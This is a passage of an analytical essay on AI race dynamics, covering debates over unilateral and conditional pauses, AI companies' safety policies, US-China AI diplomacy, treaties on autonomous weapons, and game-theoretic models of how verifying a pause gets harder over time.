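In the first row, racing gives a 77 percent chance of avoiding disaster (10 percent of 95, plus 90 percent of 75). Stopping matches this only if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause to 49 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about rivals can still disagree about stopping. Alexander assumes that most rivals would carry on and that a lead is very valuable. Someone who doubts the value of a lead could favor stopping with much less confidence that rivals would follow.

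People at Anthropic have given different impressions of how much a lead matters for safety. Shapira notes that Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, said in September that "you can't do safety from second place." In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a company that is not in front can still pull others towards safer practices, though less powerfully. If he is right, losing the lead would harm safety less than Heck's remark suggests.

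### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training, invite others to join, and move its researchers to safety and product work instead of dismissing them. The company would resume training if others did not follow. Alexander's definition covers only people who have no plan in case the race continues, and Irving says that Alexander acknowledges this late in his post. The two may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

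A trial pause limits how much a company can lose. Suppose the payoffs in the nine-developer example cover ten months, and one developer pauses alone for the first month and loses 0.5. If the other eight join it for the remaining nine months, it gains 2.7 over those months. If they don't, it goes back to work and neither gains nor loses anything more. The trial is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance that all eight will join is above about 19 percent. If it had promised to pause for all ten months regardless, that chance would have to be above about 69 percent.

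Selfish rivals with those payoffs would never join. Irving's plan therefore assumes that at least some rivals are conditional supporters who are waiting for someone to go first, or that a pause would lead a government to step in. A rival that wants the lead can wait for the trial to end. But a company that doesn't know what kind of rivals it has would learn something about them from the trial, and its pause would show its intentions more convincingly than another statement.

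Irving doubts that a company will more readily promise to pause if others do than pause by itself. Many people assume it will, because it may never have to act on the promise. But to keep such a promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and start at once. Anthropic's February policy is evidence for Irving's view, since the company admits that it often won't know whether its conditions for delay apply.

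The trial doesn't remove this difficulty, because at the end the company still has to decide whether others have followed. If OpenAI stopped its largest training run but kept improving an existing model, Anthropic would have to judge whether that counted. The trial's advantage is that the company has already stopped by then, so uncertainty about the others need not be a reason to continue development.

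### Other objections to waiting for rivals

Mowshowitz starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally to help even Plan C, though he admits the effect is unclear.

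Mowshowitz argues, in part, that resignations change other people's minds. Alberto reports that safety concerns became mainstream after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, shortly before Amodei's September essay. This is only weak support, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people the same summer. Mowshowitz also doubts the companies could use a lead well. Judging by how they work now, he thinks they would probably fail to carry out the safety plan even if it were sound.

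The lead might also be too short. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka finds it extremely wild to think that one side could solve the problem alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander's 90 percent estimate is for a very well executed version of the plan, so people who expect the companies to perform no better than they do today can reasonably use a much lower figure.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the kind of reasoning behind Plan C. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Under Plan C, the careful side should race because it is the careful side. But rivals may just as sincerely believe that they are the careful ones, and if they all follow this advice, nobody holds back. Buterin says that in practice the plan is the same as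 openly trying to dominate other countries.

His argument is strongest where nobody can check who is really careful. The studies of ChatGPT users described earlier suggest that people easily believe their own use of AI is more acceptable than other people's, and company leaders may do the same. The argument is weaker where outsiders can measure how careful each company is. A rule that the company with the best independently tested safeguards should go ahead would treat every company alike, though competitors would still have to accept the tester's verdict.

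Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every opportunity to delay it, whatever their rivals do. By that standard, Amodei should adopt the 60- to 90-day wait now. But the principle assumes that the company's restraint would delay the disaster. If Anthropic is right that a careful company's pause could leave the world less safe, Häggström's own concern for the outcome might favour carrying on, so he also has to show that Anthropic is wrong.

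### What the companies' conduct suggests

Conditional support fits much of what the companies did. A conditional supporter takes minor precautions alone and offers to take more demanding ones if others do too. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and asked for a law that would require it to wait 60 or 90 days. In the second clause of its February policy, it also promised to hold back when all its close rivals are careful. In the nine-developer example, a selfish developer would gain most by carrying on in that situation, getting 8 instead of 3. A company seeking an exemption would not want to make that promise unless it expected the condition never to be met.

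The companies have sometimes done more than conditional support requires. Selfish developers in the example sacrifice nothing until a rule binds everyone, yet Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI paused one. Both companies may have acted out of concern about the danger. The delays may also have been smaller sacrifices than they seem, since outsiders don't know how close Anthropic was to being ready in November. Anthropic listed its shares that month, and a reputation for caution may be worth money to it. Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the listing.

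None of the companies' main proposals would exempt the company that made it. Anthropic comes closest to exempting itself by supporting restrictions that apply only to China. Amodei wants to limit China's access to advanced chips while democratic countries slow down, and The New Indian Express points out that America would then be slowing down and widening its lead at the same time. But the third step of his proposal would eventually bind both sides, and Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

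Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it circulated privately to a few congressional offices, is harder to defend. After the text leaked, critics objected that it would override important parts of state law and make it very difficult for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly, in exchange for a strong national standard, and would revise the text. Mowshowitz did not think the draft's standard was strong (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

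The bill would have freed Anthropic's rivals from the same state laws, so it was not strictly self-exemption. It is closer to what Italy, France and Germany did when they sought light duties for every developer. By November, Amodei was publicly arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that it should not weaken companies' liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The company may have changed its position because it had listened to its critics, or only because it had noticed what was popular.

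The rest still cannot be classified. While no agreement exists, a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown and one that plans to cheat on it would both buy more chips. Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, which its critics hold against it, are therefore little evidence of either intention. Altman's and Hassabis's statements fit conditional support, but so far only Altman has acted on any of his, by letting evaluators in and pausing a run. Musk has not promised to slow research under any condition, so there is even less evidence about him.

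OpenAI could test Anthropic's sincerity by adopting its own waiting period and letting evaluators confirm it. If Anthropic then lengthened its 14-day waiting period, it would be behaving like a conditional supporter, but if it found reasons not to, that would strengthen the case for a less flattering explanation. Anthropic also faces a test that doesn't depend on anyone else, because Amodei has said it will delay its next model again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January.

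## Why states want each other bound and keep their own freedom

A government can make every AI company in its territory wait 60 days before using a new model, but no authority can impose the same wait on every government. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let members leave. The UN Security Council comes closest, because its decisions bind every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto those decisions, so the Council cannot restrain either leading AI power, the United States or China, against its will.

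States therefore can't use the kind of vote that worked for the nine developers, which also bound those who voted no. A state that signs a treaty binds only itself, which is one reason treaties tend to stop gaining members once outsiders do better than members.

Military rivalry also makes it worse to be the only one restrained. Suppose two states would each get 3 from a joint limit on AI, 2 from breaking it while the other complied, and 0 from racing each other. A state that complied alone would lose business and get −5, so it should comply if it is more than 83 percent confident that its rival will too. If it also expects to lose military security worth 15, its payoff from complying alone falls to −20, and it needs to be more than 95 percent confident, even though the joint limit is still worth 3.

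### How Washington and Beijing responded

Dario Amodei published his call for slower AI development on Saturday, September 12. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the next day President Trump played down calls for his government to intervene, saying the United States was ahead. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody.

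Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

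Neither measure slows anyone down. After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and estimated its lead at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was objecting to inspection as well as restraint, and any serious agreement would need both.

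An incident channel is useful even to countries that intend to keep racing to develop AI. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's power grid, both governments would want to prevent a war over it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an incident and which people would answer at each end. Neither government gave up much by agreeing to the channel, so the agreement is little evidence that they would accept a limit on development.

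The United States and China went slightly further in November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that they should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The day after the meeting, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), nobody has said what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

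Bessent also reported an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over the technology itself, where "we must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

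Trump's position has changed since September. He now says he would accept "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he still opposes what he calls globalist regulation. Xi has publicly favoured coordination but has not publicly named any limit that China would accept. Both positions are as consistent with conditional support as with a plan to let the other side slow down first. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, work that governments could begin before deciding whether they want one.

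### Asking China to slow down while denying it chips

Amodei's plan for China starts with the agreements he thinks easiest to reach. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes the four levels:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on AI that improves itself
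4. a limit on the overall pace of development, or even a pause

He argues that a speed limit slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and could add a lot of safety. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but are held back by a shortage of computing power. If that is right, the controls make it safer for America to slow down, because China is less likely to overtake it. Amodei also supports them because he believes a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

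Chinese critics see the combination as an attempt to hold China back. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks, more neutrally, what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted its partner's computing power. In June, after an earlier call by Anthropic for a slowdown, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly just filed confidentially to list its shares.

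Chinese state media have their own reasons to discredit the controls, but the objection doesn't depend on their credibility. The controls restrict only China, and Amodei defends them by pointing to the character of China's government. A Chinese official could sincerely make the same argument in reverse. Offering to lift the controls in stages as China accepted inspection would answer part of the objection, because the controls would become a term of the agreement rather than a restriction on others.

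Washington has instead tightened its export controls. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, China's foreign ministry called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*).

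Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, objects that chip controls don't address the reason a country in second place keeps racing. He cites the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which such a country stops when it becomes more afraid of disaster, not when it runs short of chips. He notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Evidence about accidents might do more than chip controls to persuade China to stop racing, though it would not protect America if China remained unconvinced.

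### A human rights treaty that leaves out national security

States have already negotiated a binding treaty on AI that protects their freedom of action on security. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States and ten other non-members also took part in the negotiations. The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

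Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. A government can therefore sign the convention, apply it to its hospitals and welfare offices, and leave out its intelligence service. The EU's AI Act contains a similar exclusion.

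Every party can use the exemption, so no state gains an advantage over the others. In the nine-developer example, this is closer to all nine exempting themselves than to one getting an exemption while the other eight hold back. The self-exemption is clearer inside each country, where the government accepts rules for ordinary public bodies but exempts its security services.

Free-riding between states only partly explains this. If a government uses AI to watch its own citizens, most of the harm stays within its borders, so other governments have little material reason to insist on restraint. Governments also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a public account of how an intelligence service uses AI could help the people it is watching. But that reason justifies confidential oversight, which the convention could have required.

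Each party must address the risks from private companies, but here too it may choose how, either by applying the convention's obligations to them directly or by taking other measures. This flexibility made the treaty easier to join, but it also let each government decide how much joining would change.

### Defining a dangerous weapon as one you don't have

The same preference for freedom of action has shaped talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

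A state can support a ban without giving anything up by defining the banned weapon narrowly. In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its position paper listed the features such a weapon would have, including no human control at any point in its mission, no way to stop it once launched, and an ability to learn and evolve beyond what people expected. Few armed forces would want a weapon they couldn't stop. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off after launch would not meet this definition.

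British military doctrine long reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. Britain could therefore say it had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any, while continuing to develop systems that other countries would have called autonomous.

A state can have an honest reason to want a narrow definition. For decades, ships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly, and a broad ban might cover these guns. But a state that wanted to protect only such defences could propose an exception for weapons that fire at missiles. A definition that also leaves out weapons that hunt people is harder to justify this way.

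The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty outright. They would leave every state free, so they aren't seeking an exemption only for themselves. They resemble the developer with a large lead that votes against a universal rule because it expects to lose more than it gains. Seven weeks before the latest conference, the American defence secretary announced a new command to expand the use of AI and drones.

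In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on a binding instrument. The General Assembly decides by vote, but its resolutions are not binding. Parties to the weapons convention can adopt binding rules, but they decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. Even if each party independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 percent.

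The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Government experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

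The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might make their use less respectable, but at first it would bind mainly the states already willing to hold back. The understanding between Trump and Xi includes two major military powers, but each can still decide how much human involvement is enough and which actions count as "major".

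### Why a pause becomes easier to break

States that agree to a limit have to find out whether the others are keeping it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If inspectors find secret development in time, the country that complied restarts its own programme, and the country that cheated loses most of what it hoped to gain.

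Both countries keep acquiring chips, which they can use to serve customers without breaking the agreement. But a country that decides to cheat after two years has far more computing power for its secret programme than it would have had on the first day.

The effect is easiest to see with two equal countries. Suppose that a secret programme gains a decisive lead once it has made as much progress as an open one would make in its first 12 months. In Gan's example computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. If a secret programme starts d months into the pause, the time it needs is

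12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This time is 12 months at the start, 7.0 months after a year of full compliance, and 3.9 months after two years. It doesn't quite halve each year because a shorter programme benefits less from chips that arrive while it is running.

Gan's main example has a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as it catches up. After a year of compliance, a secret programme would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7. The gap between the countries' declared models stays the same throughout, so it doesn't show that the time to respond is shrinking.

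### When inspection costs more than the agreement is worth

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without being caught in time gets 3.2, and the one that waited gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

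Let P be the chance of catching a secret programme in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2P on average, so complying is at least as good when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2P, that is, when P is at least about 32 percent.

Inspections reveal cheating at random moments, and detecting it more often costs more. If inspectors have w months to catch a breakout, a 32 percent chance of catching it costs each country about 10.34/w, so halving the time doubles the cost. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspection. They will therefore pay for a 32 percent chance only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months.

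| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs | Inspection bill for each country | Value of the agreement after the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at about month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a five-year joint pause, from 2035 to 2040. To last that long, an agreement would have to make inspection much cheaper or cheating much slower than in this example.

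Several changes move the date:

| Change to the example | When the agreement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The complying country takes two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It is never worthwhile |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It is never worthwhile |

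If inspection costs half as much, the agreement remains worthwhile through month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

These results give some support to Amodei's combination of restraint and chip controls. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9. But if the leader also expects to win 55 percent of control in a race instead of 50, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. With nothing else changed, the agreement then fails at month 10.8. Controls that allow more time to respond can also make China less willing to stay in the agreement.

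Gan's dates are illustrations, since nobody knows how much either government values survival, control or inspection. A 32 percent chance of being caught would also deter only a government that calculates coolly. One that decided to cheat anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To keep that chance down to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to give up about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

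A very dangerous race can make the threat to restart less credible. When Gan uses the model's own estimate of an 80 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather let the follower get ahead than restart. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after about six months, and the agreement is worthwhile only from then until about month 10. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though the leader would still reach the final level of AI first after the scheduled restart. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less to fear.

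The model includes the resources that inspection uses but not the secrets it exposes. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work on arms control Gan cites, argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less safe. Inspectors checking a data centre for forbidden AI training might also learn how to attack it.

A cap on chips could slow the growth of computing power during the pause. Gan takes that growth as given and doesn't test this. Inspectors would probably find chips easier to count than research progress, but countries would have to give up chips they wanted for ordinary business and their armed forces.

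### The test ban covered what other countries could detect

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union largely avoided the need for inspections by banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a wider ban would require. The Soviet Union had offered up to three a year, while the United States wanted seven.

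The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout, a large benefit on its own, but the nuclear powers that signed it moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons. France and China stayed out, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964. The treaty survived because a few tests by outsiders didn't cancel the members' gains.

The same approach to AI would limit what outsiders can observe, such as the construction of very large data centres. But governments care most about what happens inside those buildings, which outsiders can't see. The limit could also push developers towards smaller, scattered sites or more efficient methods, as the test ban pushed testing underground. It would achieve little if the hidden work were just as dangerous. A single AI project outside the agreement might also cause the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent,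 whereas one nuclear test by a state outside the test ban added some fallout.

The missile treaties that Amodei cites have a related weakness as a precedent. Countries could use satellites to count each other's missiles, but nobody can yet measure as reliably how fast AI is improving itself, and nobody knows what limit would leave both sides secure.

### Montreal made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 solved a different part of the problem, getting states to join. It limited chemicals, mainly used in refrigerators and spray cans, that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing those chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop exporting to them. Each new member therefore reduced the market open to outsiders. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A fund set up in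 1990 paid poorer countries' extra costs. Eventually every state in the United Nations joined.

Unusually favourable economics helped trade restrictions work. Companies were developing substitutes, and the United States would have gained from acting alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unilateral American cuts would bring the country benefits about 65 times their cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the notation of the nine-developer example, b was greater than c for the United States, the largest consumer. Its participation didn't depend on a threat, and it had a good reason to bring in other countries.

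No safe substitute offers everything governments want from the most powerful AI, especially military advantage. Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to software. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but people can download an open model anywhere, and an army doesn't need an export market for the AI it builds for itself.

Chips suit Montreal's method better, because they are physical goods and only a few companies can make the best ones. But the United States has already cut China off from most of them, so it can't use that threat to get China to accept an agreement. Such a threat would also carry less force now. Bessent says that China has placed few orders for the H200, an Nvidia chip that Washington allowed it to buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping such chips there.

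The United States could instead offer access to better chips as a reward for accepting inspection. That would give China something it could not get by staying out, as the Montreal Protocol's trade terms did for its members. But it would also leave the United States less time to respond to a secret breakout. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States could therefore offer the chips safely only if the inspections were cheap and fast enough to make up for the lost time.
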